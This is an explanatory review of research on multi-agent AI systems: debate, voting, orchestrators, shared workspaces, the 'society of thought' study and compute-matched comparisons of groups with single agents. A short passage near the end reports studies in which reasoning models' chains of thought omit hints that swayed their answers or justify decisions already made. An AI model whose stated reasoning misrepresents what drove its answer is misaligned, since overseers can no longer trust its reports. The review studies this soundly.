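Debate can make the final vote less accurate. In the example, a majority of the five agents is right 83.7 per cent of the time before the debate and 82.6 per cent after one round. Each agent is still as accurate on average, but their errors become correlated, because an unlucky set of first answers makes all five more likely to be wrong.

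One of the argument's two assumptions is that an agent is exactly as likely to be right as the agents whose answers it reads are on average. Otherwise, an agent would improve among stronger agents and decline among weaker ones. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by showing that a suitable average over the whole group still has no tendency to rise or fall.

The other assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one ball to the urn. The model therefore leaves out the reasoning that debate is supposed to contribute. If a correct answer with a clear explanation added three balls and a wrong answer only one, the agents would improve from round to round. The theorem does not rule out useful debate where correct reasoning persuades agents more than incorrect reasoning does. That again depends on demonstrability,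 the condition that psychologists found for human groups.

Experiments can test whether real agents behave like counters. When Choi and colleagues ran debates among small models from 2024, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. This fits the urn model, but it doesn't prove that the agents ignored the reasons, which may have misled them about as often as they helped.

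### Giving correct answers more weight

If debate resembles a fair game, improving it means tilting the game towards correct answers. Choi and colleagues first did this using an answer key. Once an agent gave the correct answer, the experimenters fixed that answer for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers could still change theirs. Accuracy rose sharply, but no real system can use this method without an answer key.

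Their two practical versions used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the correct one. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time and otherwise answered afresh. Both versions did better than ordinary debate, but on average neither beat a simple vote taken before the debate began. Neither method can correct a group whose majority starts out wrong.

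ExComm uses a check from outside the group instead. After each step of a task, a central program collects every agent's current beliefs and lists the contradictions. It investigates each one with tools such as code execution or web search. Only the agents involved in the contradiction receive the result. They add it to their notes without deleting their original belief, because the check may be wrong.

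Suppose one agent thinks that a company opened its first factory in 1962 and another thinks 1967. In an ordinary debate, each would read the other's whole answer and might adopt its mistakes as well as its facts. Under ExComm, both would receive a short note with the date that the search supports. The agents never see one another's notes, which helps to keep their approaches separate, and another part of the program prompts an agent to change its plan if it duplicates another agent's. The check starts from a disagreement, so if all the agents believe 1967, they may never find out that the factory opened in 1962.

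### Merging answers and dividing work

Votes and debates usually end with one of the answers that the agents proposed. In mixture-of-agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model instead writes a new answer based on the agents' answers. In their main version, six models answer the question separately. The same six then each read all the answers and write an improved one. Finally, one model, the aggregator, reads the improved answers and writes the answer that the user sees.

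If one draft of a travel plan has the best route and another has the correct train times, the aggregator can use both, whereas voting would mean choosing one draft. But the aggregator may not keep the correct train times, and its fluent text may hide a contradiction that a voter or debater would have exposed. The agents who wrote the drafts don't get a chance to object to such errors.

In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that several answers from the single best model often gave the aggregator better material than answers from a mixture of models. Mixing models is useful because they make different mistakes, but weak models also add more mistakes.

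An orchestrator is a lead agent that splits a task into parts, writes instructions for other agents (sub-agents), and combines their reports. Each sub-agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. A sub-agent can therefore read hundreds of pages and return a summary, leaving the orchestrator free to think about the whole task.

When one AI agent delegates research to others, the results depend a good deal on its instructions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of its research system went wrong when the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The company's engineers found that each sub-agent needed a clear objective, a format for its report, advice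 on which tools and sources to use, and limits on what to cover.

An orchestrator has an advantage over Hugh, the official with ten minutes to decide about his town's minibuses. It can read both reports, notice that many passengers use wheelchairs, and send the question about minibus capacity back with that information. But it can only do this if the sub-agent's summary mentions the wheelchairs. The sub-agent has to guess which details will matter to other parts of the task, which it usually can't see.

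### The shared workspace

Agents can also coordinate without a leader if they all write to the same place. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of this method. Several identical agents start at the same time with the same task, tools and advice on how to communicate. Each agent thinks separately and has a private folder for rough work, but they share all other files.

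Agents communicate mainly through a shared log, where any agent can add messages but nobody can delete them. Agents read it when they choose, so they don't have to wait for one another as they would between rounds of a debate. Other shared records list the approaches agents have adopted, the evidence against those approaches, and each attempt's score.

At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. Only one agent can create a given folder, so two agents can't get the same slot. The agent then reads what the others have claimed and declares a different approach. The folders don't guarantee that the agents' ideas differ, so the designers rely on the agents following their instructions.

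Suppose four agents are trying to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One starts with the largest pieces, another builds up row by row, a third makes random swaps, and a fourth looks for groups of pieces that fit together neatly. When the fourth agent finds a better packing, it posts the score and enough detail for the others to reproduce the packing. The third agent may then apply its random swaps to the new packing. If it does, its instructions require it to keep at least one meaningful variation of its own, so that the agents don't all end up doing the same thing.

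An agent is supposed to adopt someone else's approach only after seeing a clearly better result on the score board. The score board relies on a verifier, a test or scorer that shows whether a solution is correct or better than the last one. In the urn example, a verifier lets the agents ignore blue balls. One agent with a better packing can redirect the whole team, even if the other three were confident in a worse one.

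Park and colleagues think this difference explains why communicating helped their teams but had not helped agents in many debates. In their tests, the benefit disappeared on tasks where the agents lacked reliable feedback about which partial solution was better. A score board is therefore of little use for questions such as whether a contract is fair, unless people first agree on how to score the answers.

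Reading also becomes a problem as a team grows. Four agents can follow one log without much trouble. According to Patel's interview with Brown, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assigned to the equations of fluid flow used 130 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). An agent that tried to follow everything would have faced 10,000 times its average share of 13 million tokens, so a very large team needs some way to decide which findings to pass on, and to whom.

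### Training agents to communicate

In the methods above, people decide in advance how the agents will communicate. Developers can also let agents learn this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and an algorithm makes the ones that lead to rewards more likely.

In *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, Stengel-Eskin proposes using games between a speaker and a listener to teach agents communication skills, such as expressing the right amount of confidence. In a simple game, the speaker might answer a question and say how sure it is, and the listener would then accept or reject the answer. The speaker would earn a reward if the listener accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. A speaker that always sounded certain would do badly, because the listener couldn't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

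Another skill is to respond well to persuasion. Training has to include both good and bad attempts at persuasion, because an agent that never changes its mind gains nothing from a discussion and one that always gives way will abandon correct answers. Stengel-Eskin also wants agents to report their reasoning faithfully, since otherwise another agent may spend its time checking reasons that didn't lead to the answer. Agents with all three skills would behave less like the urns in Choi and colleagues' model, because an answer's influence would depend more on how well founded it was.

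At a 2025 conference, OpenAI still presented multi-agent systems as formal, fixed hierarchies, according to Understanding AI. It has since trained agents together that work towards common objectives and organize themselves differently for different tasks.

When agents share a reward, it is hard for them to learn which messages help. Suppose ten agents solve a problem because one sent a crucial message, while the other nine sent useless ones. If the whole team gets the same reward, the algorithm reinforces the useless messages along with the crucial one. Over thousands of attempts the useful habits should stand out, but each attempt with a large team takes a lot of computation. Rewarding each agent only for its own success would make it clearer who deserves credit, but it would also remove the reason to help others. The agents also change throughout training, so a way of asking for help that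 works with an agent's current partners may fail after those partners have changed.

Brown gave a more specific reason why the training was "a very difficult thing". He said in September 2026 that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. They seemed to prefer working by themselves. A model that has practised only long, uninterrupted chains of thought has never had to stop halfway, judge whether another agent's message matters, and then resume. Brown attributed the later progress mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, and did not say what else OpenAI had changed.

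## Does a single AI model already reason like a group?

A model trained to reason alone may still learn to reason like a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that a reasoning model's chain of thought works like a conversation among several perspectives that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought" and argue that it helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who worked on the study, later cited it in their *Science* essay as evidence that reasoning is social even inside one model.

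If one model can hold a useful discussion with itself, using several agents is worthwhile only if they add something that such a discussion lacks.

### Counting conversations

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to six models from 2024 and 2025. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers mainly compared these with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which share their origins but learned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. All six had to write out their reasoning before answering.

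Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted how often four behaviours appeared in each chain of thought. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more common each behaviour was in the reasoning model.

| Behaviour | What Gemini looked for | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The text asks a question, then answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | The text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
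| Conflict | The text disagrees with or corrects something | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | The text combines conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The first figure, which the study gives as 0.345, is the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 in the share of chains with at least two question-and-answer exchanges, on the same problems and after adjusting for length. If 40 of every 100 V3 chains had that many, about 74 of every 100 R1 chains would. The figure doesn't mean that R1 asked 34.5 per cent more questions.

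The adjustment is necessary because longer texts contain more of almost everything. R1 averaged 3.2 conflicts per chain and V3 averaged 1.5, but after the adjustment the gap in the table is 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The main text reports R1's other three results, but this one appears only in a supplementary table. The omission is awkward because the theory is about internal debate, although QwQ's result does fit it.

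On one chemistry problem, for example, R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." V3 went through the reactions in order, never backtracked, and reached the wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate". Harder problems also led to more self-correction. Graduate-level science questions produced about six conflicts per chain of reasoning, compared with half a conflict for simple true-or-false logic. A person working alone would probably show the same pattern.

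### Are there several thinkers in the text?

Gemini also estimated the number of perspectives in each chain, described each perspective's expertise, and answered a personality questionnaire on its behalf. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the averages in the study's charts at 2.9 perspectives for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. In the chemistry example, Gemini found five perspectives, including a disagreeable "critical verifier".

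To check these estimates, the researchers removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 public debates and asked Gemini to work out how many people were speaking and who said what. Its speaker counts were close to the true numbers. It matched 82 per cent of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether Gemini would find only one speaker in the notes of someone working through a problem alone.

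The instructions given to Gemini make overcounting likely. They list "wait," "let me check," and a move from calculating to verifying as possible signs of a new perspective. By that standard, someone who adds up a restaurant bill and then checks it could count as two perspectives. In one of the study's examples, V3 rewrote a sentence, and Gemini found a single perspective in its reasoning but still counted two perspective shifts and a conflict. The counts evidently include changes of direction even when there is only one thinker.

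A human rater and a second model mostly agreed with Gemini's counts of the four behaviours. This shows that different raters can apply the definitions similarly, but all three could be counting self-correction.

The researchers also point to a small model that began to write "we" during training, which they interpret as two personas recognising that they are a group, but mathematicians who write alone also say "we". In the published example, one "persona" tries sums, the other remarks that none has worked, and they never find a solution.

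### Making a model more conversational

Kim and colleagues couldn't tell from counting whether conversation improves accuracy, so they also altered a model's internal activity. They used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), which had learned from R1's output. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separated the model's activity into 32,768 features, patterns that tend to appear with particular kinds of text. They chose a feature associated with expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model wrote.

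The researchers tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 works. The model solved 27.1 per cent of the problems normally, 54.8 per cent with the feature strengthened and 23.8 per cent with it weakened. Strengthening the feature also made all four conversational behaviours more common.

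One internal change roughly doubled the model's accuracy, from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, but the comparison doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant, so some of the gain may come from more compute. In a published example, the change affected the length of the model's search as well as its style. The task was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unaltered model wrote one short paragraph, used numbers it didn't have, and got the answer wrong. The altered model searched for many times longer, repeatedly writing "Wait" and trying other combinations until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

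As a partial control, the researchers strengthened 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 problems. The conversational features did about four percentage points better on average. This suggests that conversational features help somewhat in general, but the effect is far smaller than the 28-point gain from the hand-picked feature.

Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check an answer against the target nearly six more times per chain. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, which is mostly admiring, points out that an unknown process could produce both the conversational text and the better reasoning. For example, the feature might make the model less likely to stop. The model would then write "wait" more often and solve more problems, even if the conversational wording contributed nothing.

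### Training on dialogues and monologues

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to play Countdown. The reward for each attempt was

0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format),

where each term was 1 or 0. Nothing in the reward favoured conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, while questions and conflicts became more common. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to abandon one attempt and start another, with little of the synthesis that people hope for from a discussion.

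The researchers then tested whether the style itself helped. Before the reward training, they showed some copies of the model 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solved problems together, and showed other copies ordinary single-voice solutions to the same problems. They repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size from Meta.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
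|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two Qwen versions later reached about the same accuracy, so the dialogues helped that model learn faster but gave it little lasting advantage. The accuracy gap between the two Llama versions widened.

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* considers this the most convincing part of the study because the format was the only difference between the two sets of examples. However, the study's samples show another difference. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. In the dialogue, one character wrongly rules out the pair that gives the answer, 72, and another catches the mistake. The monologue contains no mistakes. Training on such dialogues therefore gave a model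 examples of errors being corrected, which such monologues lack.

Earlier work suggests this difference could matter. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained the same two small models on Countdown. Llama improved little unless they first showed it examples of checking and backtracking, in which case it caught up with Qwen. The examples helped even when their final answers were wrong, and they didn't need to include several characters. A fairer test of the society of thought would compare dialogues with monologues in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes. If the dialogues still produced better results, that would suggest the conversational form itself helps.

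Dialogues about Countdown also helped models learn more quickly to identify false political claims, which is good evidence that the benefit transfers to another kind of task. But the researchers compared these models only with models that had no preparation, so monologues might have helped just as much.

### Where the accuracy comes from

The study also estimates how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy came from social behaviour. It uses mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of a link between two things that works through a third from the part that doesn't. The analysis covers the four behaviours above and social roles such as asking, giving opinions, agreeing and showing tension. The researchers attribute more than 20 per cent of the accuracy advantage to social behaviour.

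In the supplement's figures, almost all the net credit goes to "positive" moments, such as agreement or satisfaction. Reasoning models had about four more of these per chain, and each was associated with a 2-percentage-point increase in accuracy, for a total of about 8 points. Question-and-answer exchanges add 3.6 points, but perspective shifts and conflicts, the behaviours most like a debate, are associated with slightly lower accuracy and together subtract 3.6 points.

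The order of events may explain this. In the Countdown example, the model wrote "Perfect!" after it had found the answer, so this kind of satisfaction can't have caused the success. Changes of direction, meanwhile, pile up when a model is stuck. Mediation analysis cannot separate cause from effect here because nobody varied the behaviours independently.

The supplement also gives two figures for how much of the advantage the measured behaviours don't explain: 25.3 points in a table and 6 points in the text. The larger figure fits the claim that social behaviour accounts for a little over a fifth of the total advantage. If it is correct, most of the advantage comes from something other than social behaviour.

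In their essay, Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the accuracy advantage of models such as R1. The study doesn't support a claim that strong, because its interventions used much smaller models and mainly one number game, and its analysis of the large models was observational.

### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect count of the voices in the text would not show how the model produced it. The LessWrong essay offers several explanations that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain phrases help it reason, it may contain internal representations of distinct reasoners that exchange ideas, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether they have found a simulated group or one mind simulating a group.

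Other experiments show that a chain of thought can be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. R1 did so 74.8 per cent of the time, so its apparent discussions sometimes omit something that affected the result. Every model family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

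*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how four open models decide whether to comply with possibly harmful requests. The researchers kept the opening of a chain of thought and measured how much the decision varied when the model continued from there. Once they kept the first fifth of the chain, the decision hardly varied. Most of the remaining text justified a decision the model had in effect already reached.

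This finding probably doesn't carry over to Countdown, where a model that can't find the solution immediately has to try combinations of numbers and write down the results. On such problems, the chain of thought serves as working memory, so what the model writes affects what it can do next, whereas a debate about whether to answer a dangerous question can have little effect on the model's decision.

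### What another agent would have to add

All the voices in a chain of thought come from the same parameters, so a mistake built into those parameters can affect the critic as well as the proposer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found such a blind spot in four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. When judging sources, the models responded to methods that sounded respectable but treated dubious numbers much like plausible ones. Turning on reasoning did not fix this.

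More reasoning also seems to help less when it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is correct. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that more reasoning did little to improve models' judgments of critiques on conceptual questions. While a model playing Countdown can check its answer, one that argues with itself about philosophy may have no way to tell which side is right.

When a model is confident in a wrong approach, reflection can also strengthen that confidence, a problem the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "degeneration of thought". A separate agent might steer the model toward another approach, especially if that agent runs on a different model, but models from different companies often share errors.

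Copies of the same model can each reach an answer before reading the others', which voices in a single chain of thought can't do because each new voice has access to all the earlier text. But copies lose this independence once they start to talk to each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a debate among ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 100 difficult exam questions. The debate scored 90 per cent, compared with 85 for a single agent, but used almost 15 times as much text. During the debate, the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 93 to 91 per cent, whereas it rose to 94 per cent when each copy reviewed its own work alone.

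Personas are an easier way to add variety. *CHOIR* (2026) combines the reasoning that one model produces while playing people of different genders, races, religions, ages and disabilities, which improved results by 15.1 per cent on average. A persona gives the model no new facts, so it presumably helps by drawing out different lines of reasoning that the model could already produce. Evans says in VentureBeat's *AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy* that a useful debate needs participants whose views and dispositions make disagreement inevitable.

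Other agents can give a model information it lacks, such as the results of the town's passenger survey, and can add working memory of their own. Adopting a persona can't supply that information or enlarge the model's context window.

A compute-matched test of discussion between agents should therefore include a single agent that argues with itself and can read the same documents as the group.

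## Do groups of AI agents beat one agent given the same computing power?

On most reasoning questions researchers have tested, a group of agents does no better than a single agent with the same compute, and often does worse. Groups have done well on some tasks that split into independent parts, and one comparison on exam questions slightly favours them. Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and some matched the compute of the two sides only loosely.

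### Why early results misled

Early papers on debate often compared a group with one agent that answered immediately. Debaters write out their reasoning and get several attempts, so they might win such a comparison even if debating contributed nothing. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a 2025 review for a machine-learning conference, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and added two stronger single-agent baselines: one chain of thought, and self-consistency. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got these scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

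| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One immediate answer | 65.3% |
| The original debate method | 74.7% |
| One chain of thought | 80.7% |
| Self-consistency | 82.1% |

Debate added nine points with six calls to the model, but asking one agent to think step by step added fifteen with one call. A test of only the first two methods would not have shown the larger gain.

The paper version of the review, by Zhang and colleagues, covered four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat an immediate answer in about three quarters of comparisons. Against a single chain of thought, the two most successful methods won clearly in only 5 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the method with an angel and a devil never won clearly. Debate did even worse against self-consistency with a similar number of calls.

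Two debate methods were exceptions, beating self-consistency by one or two points on competition mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. Another, AgentVerse, did much better on one programming test than a single agent using chain of thought, but AgentVerse runs its programs to see whether they work, and the single agent did not.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports better results for the original debate method, which beat a single chain of thought on most of its datasets. Other kinds of debate, particularly an adversarial one, often did worse than that baseline. Here too, the debaters had more compute than the single agent.

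### A budget of 1,000 tokens

The example of five agents with urns of coloured balls shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Each agent was right 70 per cent of the time, and a vote after one round of debate was right 82.6 per cent of the time. If every answer takes 100 tokens, the debate needs 1,000 tokens for five first answers and five revised ones.

| Method | Tokens written | Accuracy |
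|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 70.0% |
| Vote among five separate answers | 500 | 83.7% |
| Five agents debate for one round, then vote | 1,000 | 82.6% |
| Vote among nine separate answers | 900 | 90.1% |

The debate scores 12.6 points higher than one answer but 7.5 points lower than nine separate answers, which use slightly less computing power. The table also doesn't count the tokens that debaters read. If each debater reads the other four answers, the group processes another 2,000 tokens, although models read text faster than they write it.

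Voting isn't always the right baseline either. The example assumes that errors are independent. When a model keeps making the same mistake, a single agent might do better by using the whole budget on one long chain of thought.

### One long chain of thought

Tran and Kiela (2026) used this baseline in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Their questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and require several facts in sequence. For example, an agent might have to name the river that runs through the birthplace of the wife of a particular film's director. They tested models from three families (Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5) and gave the agents no tools.

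Each side had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The single agent could use the whole allowance, while the members of a group shared it. The researchers tried five kinds of group:

- A planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.
- A planner splits the question into separate parts, which agents work on at the same time.
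- Two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- Two debaters answer and then criticise each other.
- Several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

These are average scores across the models and both benchmarks:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Ordered steps | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
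| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither the groups nor the single agent had room for useful reasoning. Some groups also exceeded the limit, because Gemini doesn't strictly enforce it. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported usage was 320 tokens for the ordered-steps group and 84 for the single agent.

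At the higher limits, systems with the same token limit used very different numbers of tokens. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, a single Qwen3 agent used an average of 1,462 and scored 27.1 per cent, while the group with a judge used 6,230 and scored 24.5 per cent. The single agent was therefore more efficient than its narrow lead in the last row suggests.

Debate did best on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0 per cent, compared with 41.9 for the single agent. Tran and Kiela also tested something close to an agent arguing with itself, by telling a single agent to list the question's ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations and choose between them before answering. It scored 45.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap. Extra compute might account for the rest. For the related model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported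 token use was more than twice as high in a debate as for a single agent under the same limit.

The groups did solve some questions that the single agent missed. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 correctly as a single agent and 337 as an ordered-steps group, but the group's 337 included 72 that the single agent got wrong. A perfect router, which always picked the correct answer when either had it, would have scored 461. The single agent might also have answered some of those 72 correctly on a second attempt.

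The group considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. This sometimes helped it find a fact that the single agent had overlooked, but sometimes it drifted from the question. In 23 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a team with a planner. The team used two to three times as much compute as a single agent but only tied with it, at 73.9 per cent each.

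### Can messages only lose information?

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that agents in a group pass on. If the group writes *M* using only *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. In the same way, a summary of a report can't reveal more about its subject than the full report does.

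The best single agent is therefore at least as accurate as the best group. If a group's rule for turning messages into answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a single agent that can see *C* could write the same messages, apply the same rule and be right just as often.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of what it sees, which no real agent does. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, but a person with ten seconds to find them would still benefit from the message "89 × 97", because it saves a lot of work. This objection is weaker when the group and the single agent get the same amount of computing power, because some member of the group had to do that work, and a single agent could have used the same tokens to do it.

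Tran and Kiela allow that a group may win by using more compute, or because a single agent has trouble using a long or confusing context. To test the second possibility, they damaged Qwen3's written reasoning before it gave an answer. When they masked 30 per cent of the words or replaced them with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 per cent the ordered-steps group did. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent did better even at the highest level of damage.

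The group may have coped better because the damage seems to have affected each agent's private reasoning but not the short results it passed on. A real agent's notes are rarely 70 per cent nonsense, but the experiment suggests that clean intermediate results can help when a long chain of thought has become unreliable. Groups can also divide up a text too long for any one agent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) includes this benefit in its review of the mixed evidence on teams.

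Because the theorem assumes that the group uses only *C*, it also has little bearing on groups whose members bring their own knowledge, such as the town's passenger survey.

### Better results on exam questions

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion about groups. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated each method's computing time, including time spent moving the model's parameters in and out of memory.

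A single chain of thought scored 64.3 per cent. With up to about 20 times as much compute, self-consistency reached 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 and mixture-of-agents 71.4. The best mixture-of-agents used five copies of the same model. Because the copies all had the same knowledge, its advantage probably came from combining their answers.

The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over self-consistency are smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which is about three points in either direction with 1,000 questions. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that similar patterns appeared across neighbouring configurations and on a second benchmark. However, they compared the best result for each method, which favours methods with more configurations because each one is another chance of a lucky high score. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, the number of agents and the number of rounds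 or layers, while self-consistency has only the number of answers.

The best method also depended on the amount of computing power available. The researchers recommend self-consistency when using up to three times the computing power of one chain of thought. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten answers, but mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models and four layers, the largest configuration that did well.

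Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, and it scored lower when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer than when it used one chain of thought. Voting was therefore the strongest single-agent method available. A reasoning model could have spent the extra compute on a longer chain of thought, and the study doesn't test whether mixture-of-agents would still have won.

### Work that splits into parts

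*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers tasks that take longer than exam questions, in which agents use tools and respond to what they find. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as single agents and in four kinds of group. The agents in a group worked separately, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or both reported to an orchestrator and talked directly with each other.

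| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and often didn't search widely enough.

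The Minecraft tasks had no such parts. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and made the wall. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Agents that worked separately did worst, at 17.0 per cent.

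It is less clear how much of the financial gain came from dividing the work and how much from extra compute. The researchers report that they gave both sides the same number of reasoning tokens, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for groups with an orchestrator. Since the overall success rates were almost the same, the groups would have used about three times as many tokens. A single agent given three times as many tokens for the financial task might have closed part of the 28-point gap.

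The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a group is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because the researchers calculated it from two statistical estimates, one of which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The other was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six kinds of task. The office tasks are a partial exception, because one kind of group did slightly better even though single agents succeeded well over 45 per cent of the time.

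### Teams of different models

ICLR Blogposts also tested whether different models make better debate partners than copies of the same model, in three-agent debates using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and the small Claude model Haiku. The next table also includes GPT-4o-mini's best single-agent score.

| Test | Three GPT-4o-minis | Three Llamas | Best mix of the two | One GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
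| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75.0% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.8% | 84.0% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.3% | 69.5% | 77.4% | 78.1% |

The best mixed team beat both teams of copies on all three tests, but it scored slightly below a single GPT-4o-mini in mathematics and programming. On MMLU it scored well above GPT-4o-mini, though the fairest comparison there would be with a single Llama 3.1 70B, for which the review gives no score. Mixing models also sometimes reduced accuracy. Replacing one of three Llamas with Haiku lowered the MMLU score from 84.2 to 70.0 per cent.

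Wunderlich and colleagues also found that weak members lowered accuracy. When they replaced two of the five large Llama models in a mixture-of-agents with a version about a ninth of the size, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 67.5 per cent. Three large models without the small ones scored 70.1 per cent.

The group's structure can also matter. In a preliminary test on web searches, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared mixed teams with teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points lower, while those made up of equals scored 2.0 points higher.

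Mixing models therefore looks most promising when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing models improved all five debate methods, but an improved debate may still be no better than its strongest member working alone with the same compute.

### Feedback on research papers

Benchmarks with short, definite answers may be poor tests of the benefits of discussion. ICLR Blogposts argues that most benchmark questions depend on a single piece of knowledge, which leaves debaters with little to discuss. Criticising a research paper seems a better test, because different readers can notice different problems.

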